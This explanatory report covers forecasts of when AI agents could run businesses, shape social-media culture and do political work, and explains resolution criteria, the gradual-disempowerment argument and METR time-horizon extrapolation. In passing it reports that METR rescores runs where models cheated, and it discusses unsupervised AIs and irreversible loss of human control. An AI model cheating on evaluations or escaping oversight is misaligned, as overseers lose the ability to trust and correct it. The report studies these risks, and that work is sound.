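# Forecasting when AI could run businesses, shape culture through social media and take part in politics

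## The three roles and the ideas needed to forecast them

AI forecasting means putting dates and probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Much of it now concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. Some forecasters think that within about two years agents will be good enough to run a business, build a following on social media and shift tastes and opinions there, and do political work such as campaigning or lobbying. Others expect this to take a decade or more.

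In Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025), the economist Anton Korinek was already predicting that within 24 months, by January 2027, agents would be suited to any job that a person can do entirely at a computer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Keeping a shop's books, posting for an influencer and writing a candidate's press releases are all white-collar work, so this forecast covers most of the work in all three roles.

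People who expect long timelines can change their minds quickly. Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recounts one case in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his own profession.

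### Why business, culture and politics belong together

The case for treating the three roles as one subject comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They worry that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI takes over the work that those systems used to need people for. Most stories about AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden takeover.

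The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the steps in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quoting the paper at length. Today's economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, which gives people influence over them that nobody has to exercise deliberately. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers cannot ignore all of them for long. This second kind of influence is easy to miss because every society so far has had it.

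If AI does the work, the second hold weakens, and the first may follow. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued in an interview with Wiblin that countries that educated their people and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies in return. He thinks this competitive advantage explains democracy more than moral progress does. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points to a similar constraint on culture. Cultures have had to keep their members productive to last, and that requirement disappears once human labour is obsolete.

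The three systems are grouped together mainly because they also affect each other. A company that replaces its staff with AI has a motive to lobby for rules that favour the change and to win over the public, and it can use the savings to pay for both. By the time voters turn to politics to protect jobs, that money could already be influencing it. When one system goes wrong, people would naturally look to the other two for a remedy, so a forecast about one alone can miss much of the risk.

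None of this requires AI that disobeys its owners, though this is one of the main points of disagreement. Mowshowitz reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that every AI will have a human owner who controls it, so any threat must come from AIs acting in concert. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their AIs act unsupervised because it is more efficient, and that owners who insist on checking everything will lose to those who don't. This prediction about how people will behave under competition might be wrong, for instance in trades where customers or insurers insist on a responsible human.

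*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. It argues that the framework assumes present institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes, and that if this is wrong, everything built on the assumption needs to be reconsidered. Mowshowitz grants that institutions often do a terrible job. He thinks they have survived because a terrible job was good enough, but it may not be if the margin for error shrinks.

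The argument depends on AI displacing people across much of an economy or a government, so forecasters have to consider scale. One shop with an AI manager, or one popular AI-written account, would not disempower anyone. The process need not take long, despite the word "gradual". Mowshowitz quotes one guess of one to five years until the loss of control becomes irreversible, and another of five to ten years for the process. Both are individual judgements, and he describes no model behind them.

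### Why two years is different from twenty

Suppose a parliament needs three years to write, pass and begin enforcing a law on who is responsible for a contract that an AI signs. If AI-run companies are twenty years away, the parliament can spend seventeen years learning from small cases before it starts. If they are two years away, the law will be a year late even if work starts now. Similarly, a student choosing a degree or a party planning its next campaign can wait for better evidence if the change is expected in the 2040s, but a change in 2028 would affect the plans they are making now.

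Lifland and colleagues draw a drastic conclusion of this type. They now expect AI that could replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, so they call it urgent to pause or slow the development of the most advanced systems. Whether or not their date is right, nobody would call for this as urgently if they expected such AI in 2046.

Even a 10% chance of a large change within two years can justify preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse. It may not justify expensive ones, because a false alarm can do harm too. A government may write rules for the wrong technology, and a student may abandon a career that would have been fine. The urgency of a near date is not evidence that the date is right, but people will find out soon if the forecaster was wrong.

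### What an agent is, and what agents can do now

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University defines agents as systems that can independently carry out fairly long and complex series of actions towards a goal, updating their plans as new information comes in. This updating separates an agent from an ordinary automated script. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example involving the company's personal agents, called dots. A dot detects that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy and, if the user agrees, starts a refund request. A chatbot without tools could only explain how to ask for the refund.

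By December 2026 the best agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The standard measure, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, is the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes with a stated success rate. In July 2026 Wiblin put the frontier at tasks of 12 to 24 human hours. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots, its agents for consumers, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, down from an entry price of $100, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).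 Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta and the startup Instinct offer rivals.

These results come mostly from work that a computer can check or from small errands. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies.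 At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Choosing what to stock, what to post or which voters to court is closer to the judgement tasks than to the software ones, so a time horizon of a working week does not mean that a model could run a business for a week.

### "Could" and "will"

A capability forecast is about when AI could do something, whether or not anyone lets it. An example is "By the end of 2028 an AI agent could run a small shop for a year without losing money." An adoption forecast is about when people will use AI for something and how widely, such as "By the end of 2028 AI will run most shops."

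It is easy to confuse claims about capability with claims about adoption. Korinek's sentence was about capability: jobs becoming "amenable" to agents. Axios introduced it with a claim about adoption, reporting that agents would start replacing humans over the next two years. Anyone who scores that forecast in January 2027 could reach opposite verdicts depending on which sentence they use.

Permission sits between the two. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can make purchases, but that OpenAI's Wallet feature, which lets US subscribers buy things inside ChatGPT, completes a purchase with the user's approval. How freely the agent shops therefore depends on more than its skill at shopping. If users start to approve everything without reading it, the agent gains freedom in practice even though its abilities haven't changed.

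Now take a forecaster who gives 50% to "AI could run a shop by the end of 2028" and 5% to "AI will run most shops by the end of 2028". This may sound like hedging, but it is consistent. Suppose that nobody hands over shops to AI on a large scale until AI can do the job. Then the second event needs the first, and it needs more besides: landlords, banks and licensing offices must deal with an AI manager, the AI must cost less than a person, and over half of all owners must make the switch before the deadline. If the forecaster thinks all of that has a 10% chance once the capability exists, the sum is

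0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5%.

The 10% is an average over early and late arrival dates for a capable agent. If one appears in early 2027, owners have nearly two years to adopt it. If it appears in November 2028, they have weeks, and the chance that most of them switch in time is close to zero.

The 10% is also the source of much of the disagreement. Somebody who shares Mowshowitz's view that competition will force owners to adopt AI might put it at 40%. With the same 50% for capability, that person gets 20% for adoption, four times as high, without disagreeing about the technology.

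People can put an AI in charge of something before it is able to do the job well. The company Andon Labs has already put AI in charge of a real shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, so "an AI runs a shop" is true today in the sense that somebody has given it the job, though it may not be able to do the job well.

### Medians, distributions and calibration

A single date or number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A probability distribution shows this by spreading the probability over all the possible outcomes. Its median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026 of the longest time horizon METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15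 hours and her 80th about 40, so she saw a 20% chance of a result below 15 hours, a 20% chance of one above 40, and a 60% chance of one in between.

Forecasts of dates work the same way. If two people both give 2032 as their median year for an AI that could run a shop, one may put a 5% chance on its arrival before 2029 and the other 25%. For someone making a decision this year, that difference matters more than their shared median. A person who puts 60% on "never" has no median year, but may still see a sizeable chance of an early date.

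Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should occur. By March 2026 Cotra already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. If the best models can now do tasks of roughly 40 hours, a working week, the outcome is near her 80th percentile, though the comparison is loose because METR has since changed its set of tasks. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results above the 80th percentile one time in five, so one high result is weak evidence of poor calibration. The "again" in her title is more worrying, because repeated misses in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is poorly calibrated.

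Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. If 30% of new cafés close within a year, a forecaster who gives every new café a 30% chance of closing is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which ones will close. Checking calibration also requires many forecasts with clear outcomes. "AI could run a shop" does not have a clear outcome yet, because two honest people could watch the same shop for a year and disagree about whether the AI had run it.

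## Stating the forecast so that it can be settled

Suppose an AI agent keeps a shop open for a year. It loses $8,000, orders 300 umbrellas in a dry spring and twice needs the owner's help to keep a supplier from leaving. One observer calls this incompetent. Another replies that many human shopkeepers do worse in their first year. They agree on the facts but can't say whether the forecast "AI will competently run a shop" has come true, because nobody defined "competently" in advance.

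Forecasters should write resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, before anyone knows whom they will favour. Large claims about AI often lack them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* questions whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has demonstrated artificial general intelligence (AGI). One person may use the term for a system that passes most exams, and another for a system that could take over any job. New test results won't settle their disagreement until they agree on a definition.

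### Four levels of competence

"Competently" can mean at least four things. The AI may help a human who still does the job. It may do the job itself but need rescues, in which a human saves the project from a failure the AI would not have fixed. It may do the job as well as a typical human in that job, without rescues. Or it may outcompete skilled humans. The table gives a possible threshold for each.

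| Level | Business | Culture on social media | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a human | In a trial with 100 small shops, owners who use the agent spend 20% fewer hours on management and earn no less | Creators who use it publish as much in 20% fewer hours and keep their audience | Campaign teams that use it reach as many voters in 20% fewer staff hours |
| Does the job with rescues | It makes every decision on stock, prices and spending in one shop for 12 months, and the shop stays open with at most 12 rescues | It chooses, makes and publishes everything on one account for 12 months and reaches 100,000 followers with at most 12 rescues | It sets the message, budget and schedule of one local campaign from launch to polling day, with at most one rescue a month |
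| Does it without rescue, as well as a typical human | It runs 20 shops for 12 months, and at least half reach the median profit of similar shops with human managers | It runs 20 new accounts for 12 months, and at least half reach the median audience of full-time human creators who started at the same time in the same genre | It manages 20 campaigns, and at least half of the candidates reach the vote share that past results predict for them |
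| Outcompetes skilled humans | For two years, its typical shop earns more than 90% of similar shops with experienced managers | For two years, its typical account gets more viewing time than 90% of professional creators' accounts, and surveys show that it shifts followers' tastes or opinions more than theirs do | Across 50 races, its candidates gain at least two percentage points more, on average, than similar candidates with professional managers |

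Other numbers would also work, provided that two opponents could check them and get the same answer. The third row uses "at least half" because half of the human-run shops also reach their own median. The top level for culture adds a survey because an account can have a huge audience without changing anyone's mind. The politics column covers only campaigns. A threshold for lobbying might count the amendments that an agent drafted and promoted and a legislature then adopted.

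Somebody who says that AI already runs shops and somebody who says it is ten years away may simply have different rows in mind.

The forecast needs a rule for what counts as a human rescue. An agent that notices a tax problem and hires an accountant deserves credit for handling it, just as a human manager would. If the agent's developer notices the problem and fixes it unasked, that is a rescue. Approvals are harder to classify. An owner who must approve every order may be contributing nothing or may be blocking one disastrous order a month, and telling which requires a log of refusals.

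### Suleyman's $100,000 test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, tried to replace "competently" with a number. In his book *The Coming Wave*, he proposed giving an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million by inventing a product, writing a business plan, finding a manufacturer and selling the item online (Fortune, 2023). Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes a shorter version from his magazine column, in which the AI must make the money "on a retail web platform in a few months". Suleyman called this a modern Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 idea of judging a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's.

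Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) quotes a Bloomberg article from that June, which said he expected an AI to pass within two years, by mid-2025. The book, published that September, gave a more cautious forecast. A passage quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts success with "a few minor human interventions" within a year, by late 2024, and probably full autonomy within three to five years, between 2026 and 2028.

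Both the date and the task then shifted. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, Suleyman said that AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years (Business Insider, 2024). A March article from the World Economic Forum (2024) describes a test without the million-dollar target, in which the AI only has to "make a profit", and gives "within the next decade" as his date for cheap, possibly open-source systems that can do this. The million-dollar target returned in January 2026, when Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, called the test the next big milestone he was watching for. Agarwal's (2026) summary in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* adds the word "legally" but mentions no sales platform or time limit.

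If he was still waiting for the milestone in January 2026, his forecast for mid-2025 had failed. The book's range for full autonomy runs until September 2028, so that forecast is still open. A newsletter post based on an interview with him, *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, describes the test as "already being passed". Checking a claim like this would require knowing which version the AI had passed and seeing the accounts, a list of human interventions and a count of failed attempts. Even "make $1 million" is ambiguous, because it could refer to sales or profit. A shop with sales of $1 million and costs of $950,000 has a profit of only $50,000.

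### Choices that change the answer

Anyone writing criteria for an AI-run business, account or campaign has to settle at least these points:

- Who does the physical work?
- Who holds the legal title?
- Does novelty or a sponsor supply the income?
- Which humans are the comparison?
- Is one success enough, or does the AI need a success rate?
- How long must the success last?
- Who decides, and from what records?

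An AI agent can order stock but can't unpack it, so if the criteria forbid human help with physical tasks, a forecast about shopkeeping becomes a forecast about robots. Suleyman's test largely avoids this, since a manufacturer makes the goods. In his column for MIT Technology Review, he conceded that a human would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Leaving the legal side to a person seems sensible, because a criterion that required the AI itself to own the company, or stand for parliament, would mostly measure how fast the law changes.

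Income is easier to get wrong, because people may visit a café out of curiosity about the AI running it, and a developer may cover its losses for publicity. Neither source of money would keep a café open once AI-run cafés were common. Similarly, people may follow a social media account out of curiosity because an AI writes it. A strict criterion would exclude sponsors' money and judge the business on its second year, when the curiosity has worn off.

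A forecast can move by years depending on which people the AI is compared with. Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would also fail Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million within months. Language Log similarly argued that many intelligent and capable people would be bad at a product-development contest or would never enter one. Suleyman's test belongs in the bottom row of the table, so an AI that fails it may still be good enough to replace an average shop manager.

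Time limits matter just as much. Hackaday joked that a spreadsheet script studying mutual funds could reach the million if it waited long enough. At a 7% annual return, money grows tenfold in about 34 years. The words "in a few months" rule this out, but the version Agarwal reports omits them.

Then there is luck. A commenter at Language Log asked how many failed products the AI gets for each hit, since fashion items and joke gifts almost always flop but occasionally make a fortune. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a company runs 100 copies of the agent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

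1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

On average two copies would succeed. If the others lost everything, the company would have spent $10 million to get $2 million back, but it could still announce that its AI had passed. Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, pointed out that anyone who could pass the test reliably would quickly gain a lot of wealth and power. The test's economic importance therefore depends on the success rate, which Suleyman didn't specify.

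### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Such a system could presumably do the desk work of a shop manager, an influencer or a campaign manager.

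Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this into something people could score. In November 2025, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, he inferred three abilities that powerful AI should have:

- It can do AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as humans do it now.
- In most scientific fields, it can do virtually all the research work that people could do remotely at any given company.
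- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He counts the forecast as false if AIs obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027. The forecast is about capability, so it can be true even if employers haven't handed over the jobs or the developer hasn't released the system. He does not say how to score a mixed result, such as AI that can do AI research but not most office jobs.

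The probability also needed interpreting, because Anthropic wrote "we expect" in one place and that such systems "could emerge" in another. Greenblatt assumed the company meant about 50%. His own estimate was about 6%.

To avoid waiting until 2027 to test the forecast, he worked backwards from a powerful AI being finished in March of that year. He took *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research, and shortened its timeline to about 60% of its original length. The speed-up in the table is how many times faster all of a company's research engineers would have to work without the AI to be as useful as they are with it.

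| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day of human work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI needs virtually no human engineers | Virtually all |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like the March row, with a speed-up of about 1.75 and tasks of nearly a day. His main reason was the trend in METR's time horizons. According to a reply under the post, evidently his, the Anthropic timeline requires the horizon to keep doubling in less than a month, while he expected a doubling to take about 5.5 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 4.5-fold if it doubled every 5.5 months and 4,096-fold if it doubled every month.

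In December 2026 the deadline is seven months away, but the intermediate predictions are due. On task length, AI has done better than Greenblatt expected but has fallen far short of the Anthropic timeline. He estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third of those METR measures. If the best models now have a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks, their horizon on ordinary company tasks is roughly 13 to 20 hours, or about two working days. He had expected one day, and the timeline required many months by September.

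His largest error concerned software engineering tasks that an AI can easily check by itself and that need few new ideas. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that the horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years at a 50% success rate. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. Partly for this reason, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He also thought that the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter, so whether "AI can do month-long software tasks" was already true depended on the kind of task and the success rate.

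How much AI speeds up engineers is a poor yardstick because nobody can observe it directly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists estimates from the first half of the year. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2. Responses to an internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4. Anthropic was ahead of the timeline's figure for June by the survey's estimate, but well behind it by Greenblatt's. Greenblatt evidently doubted the survey figure, because he wrote in April that he would radically shorten his timelines if staff really had become four times as productive.

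Estimates of past speed-ups can also change. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found progress on this measure behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. The share of code that AI writes is easier to count but less informative. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code. A useful criterion has to be observable and close to what people care about, and neither of these measures meets both conditions.

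Anthropic's chief executive has made the date of his forecast less definite. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI is likely if AI's scaling laws, the steady gains from more computing power, hold for "only a year or two longer". That suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but the condition makes the forecast harder to score, because a miss could mean that the scaling laws had failed rather than that the forecast was wrong.

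The original forecast will probably turn out false, though 6% may now be too low. Greenblatt said he would raise his probability to about 15% if engineers were working three times as fast by June 2026 and AI was usually completing tasks several weeks long. By his own estimate, the speed-up fell short of that. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace a leading company's researchers to arrive during 2027. If it arrived before July of that year, Anthropic's forecast would pass at least one of Greenblatt's three tests.

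### Three questions in place of one sentence

The sentence "AI will run businesses within two years", said in December 2026, could become any of these questions, all due on 31 December 2028:

1. Will an AI agent have made every decision on stock, prices and spending at one business for 12 months in a row, with at most 12 rescues in a public log and the business still open at the end? Humans may do the physical work, hold the legal title and cover losses.
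2. Will a published trial show that an AI agent ran at least 20 ordinary businesses for 12 months without rescue, and that at least half reached the median profit of similar businesses with human managers? Sponsors' money does not count as income, and businesses that closed during the trial count as failures.
3. Will a national statistics office have reported that AI agents make most management decisions, without a human approving each one, at 10% or more of the country's businesses with employees?

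A reasonable person might answer 85%, 10% and 2%. The probability for the single business is high because one case anywhere in the world is enough, the business is allowed to lose money, and people have already put AI in charge of real shops. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether somebody will keep a public log and whether 12 rescues will be enough.

The trial is far harder, and it has an earlier deadline than it seems to have. A 12-month trial must start by the end of 2027, so the agents must be good enough within about a year. Say the chance of that is 35%. Somebody must also find 20 businesses, pay for the trial and publish the results in time, which might have a 30% chance if the agents are good enough. Then

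0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105, or about 10%.

Most of the gap between 35% and 10% is unrelated to the AI's capability. A forecaster who cares only about capability could make the question conditional on somebody running such a trial and cancel it if nobody does.

The survey question depends on adoption. Statistics offices publish months after they collect their data, so a tenth of all employers would have to hand over management to AI by about the middle of 2028. If the chance of this is 5% once capable agents exist, the forecast is 0.35 × 0.05, or about 2%. The imaginary forecaster in the previous section who gave 5% to "AI will run most shops" was more optimistic, and to be consistent should give more than 5% to AI running a tenth of shops, because that would be easier to reach.

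Someone who thinks AI is advancing much faster might put the chance of capable agents by the end of 2027 at 70%. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability for the trial rises from about 10% to 21%, while the probability for the survey question rises only from about 2% to 3.5%. Evidence about the speed of AI progress therefore matters most for the trial. The survey answer depends much more on how quickly owners would hand over control.

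## Extending the trend in task length

A trial of AI-run shops that ends by December 2028 needs agents that are good enough by the end of 2027. One way to estimate the chance of that is to extrapolate a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily for years. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate because it puts models from 2019 and this autumn on one scale, and people outside AI research can understand its unit, hours of human work. But it is based almost entirely on software tasks, so any date estimated from it for running a shop or a campaign needs a further correction.

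### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. (If two people took two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean would be four hours, while the ordinary average would be five.) If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults.

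An AI model then tries the same tasks. METR connects the model to software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. After adjusting this set-up on a few practice tasks, METR runs the model six times on each of the remaining tasks. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rate and the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

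p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

where L is the time a human needs for the task, p is the AI's chance of success, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for L gives the 80% horizon, H / 4^(1/b).

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, which makes b about 0.8. The same curve gives it a 34% chance of finishing a 40-hour task, a 90% horizon of a little over an hour, and a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. The 99% figure is unreliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

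Finally, METR takes the models that had the longest horizons when they came out, plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a chart means a constant doubling time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often take it for the length of time the AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

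### Seven months, then about four

METR published its first trend in March 2025, finding that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about 50 minutes six years later. That 1,500-fold increase is 10.6 doublings, or one every 6.8 months, which roughly matches METR's figure.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which uses the old figures for models from before 2023, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, roughly the same seven months as before. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March and has added newer models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*,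 which tabulates METR's data file, now gives 129 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158.

The table shows the last models that METR measured on this task set, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
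| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, so the measurement of 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview shows little more than that the true figure is at least 16.

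The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses longer tasks, but its title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and notes that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. If the working week that GPT-6 Astra can manage means 40 hours, the longest task horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when that model was already available. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which is about the rate predicted from the older data. The task sets differ, so the match could be partly luck.

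### From hours to months and years

The number of doublings between a starting horizon and a target is log₂(target / H₀). From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a work month of 167 hours it is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8.

If each doubling takes 129 days, 3.8 doublings take 490 days, or about 16 months. If each takes seven months, they take about 27 months. Both periods should be counted from the model's release in February 2026. Someone who reads the chart in December 2026 and counts from then will get dates ten months too late.

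Reaching tasks that take a work month takes longer at an 80% success rate. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it requires 5.75 doublings, or about 24 months at the fast pace and 40 at the slow one. The table also includes a work year of 2,000 hours and a newer starting point, GPT-6 Astra's task length of a working week.

| Starting point | Target | Doublings | Date at 129 days each | Date at 7 months each |
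|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%: 12 hours, February 2026 | Work month | 3.8 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 50%: 12 hours, February 2026 | Work year | 7.4 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
| 50%: 40 hours, September 2026 | Work month | 2.1 | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| 50%: 40 hours, September 2026 | Work year | 5.6 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
| 80%: 3.1 hours, April 2026 | Work month | 5.75 | April 2028 | August 2029 |
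| 80%: 3.1 hours, April 2026 | Work year | 9.3 | July 2029 | September 2031 |

The newer starting point doesn't change the fast dates, as expected if the fast trend has held since February, but it brings the slow dates forward by about five months. With the 3.6-month doubling time from the November update, AI would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month of work in spring 2027, and on tasks that take a year of work in May 2028.

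The 80% rows start from Mythos Preview, which is older than GPT-6 Astra. Across the models METR measured, the 80% horizon is about a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that also holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours and, doubling every 129 days, would reach a work month between February and August 2028. That range includes April 2028, the date projected from Mythos Preview.

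By the end of 2027, the date that matters for the shop trial, the trend would put the 80% horizon at about 24 hours at the slow pace and 93 at the fast one, or between three days and a little over two weeks of work. By the end of 2028, the horizon would be between about 80 and 660 hours.

It isn't obvious which of these numbers would be enough. Running a shop for a year takes a person about 2,000 hours, but much of that time goes on orders, rotas and invoices, which METR would count as short tasks done many times. Other parts of the job can't be divided this way. For example, a manager who changes the product range in March has to remember why when sales fall in June. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes 5.6 doublings, or two years at the fast pace. Two forecasters who accept all of METR's data can therefore differ by two years because they disagree about which horizon is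 enough.

These dates are also for models that the public can use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Metavert's summary of it, the best public models in that period could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours at 80% success, and the companies' unreleased models were probably at 3 to 4 hours. At 129 days per doubling, that is a lead of four to six months. A forecast that includes unreleased models should have somewhat earlier dates.

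### How much the errors matter

An error in the starting horizon, H₀, has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If H₀ is off by a factor of k, the date moves by d × log₂ k, where d is the doubling time. An error of a factor of two therefore moves the date by one doubling time, which is about four months at the fast pace and seven at the slow one. For distant targets, an error in the doubling time matters more, because it adds up with every doubling.

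Claude Opus 4.6 shows both effects. If the doubling time is fixed at 129 days, the model's horizon interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours would put a work month at 50% success between August 2026 and November 2027. August 2026 has passed, and the early end of that range is implausible given a frontier of about a working week in November. If the starting horizon is fixed instead and the doubling time varies between 104 and 158 days, the range is March to September 2027. For a work year at 80% success, the same range of doubling times gives December 2028 to April 2030.

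The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. METR calculates the intervals by drawing random samples of its tasks and fitting the curve again each time. When a model solves nearly everything, the fitted curve depends on whether the sample includes the few tasks it fails. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of over eight hours in the set. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably. Understanding AI reports that after the Opus 4.6 result, METR's David Rein insisted that staff were not exaggerating when they warned about noise.

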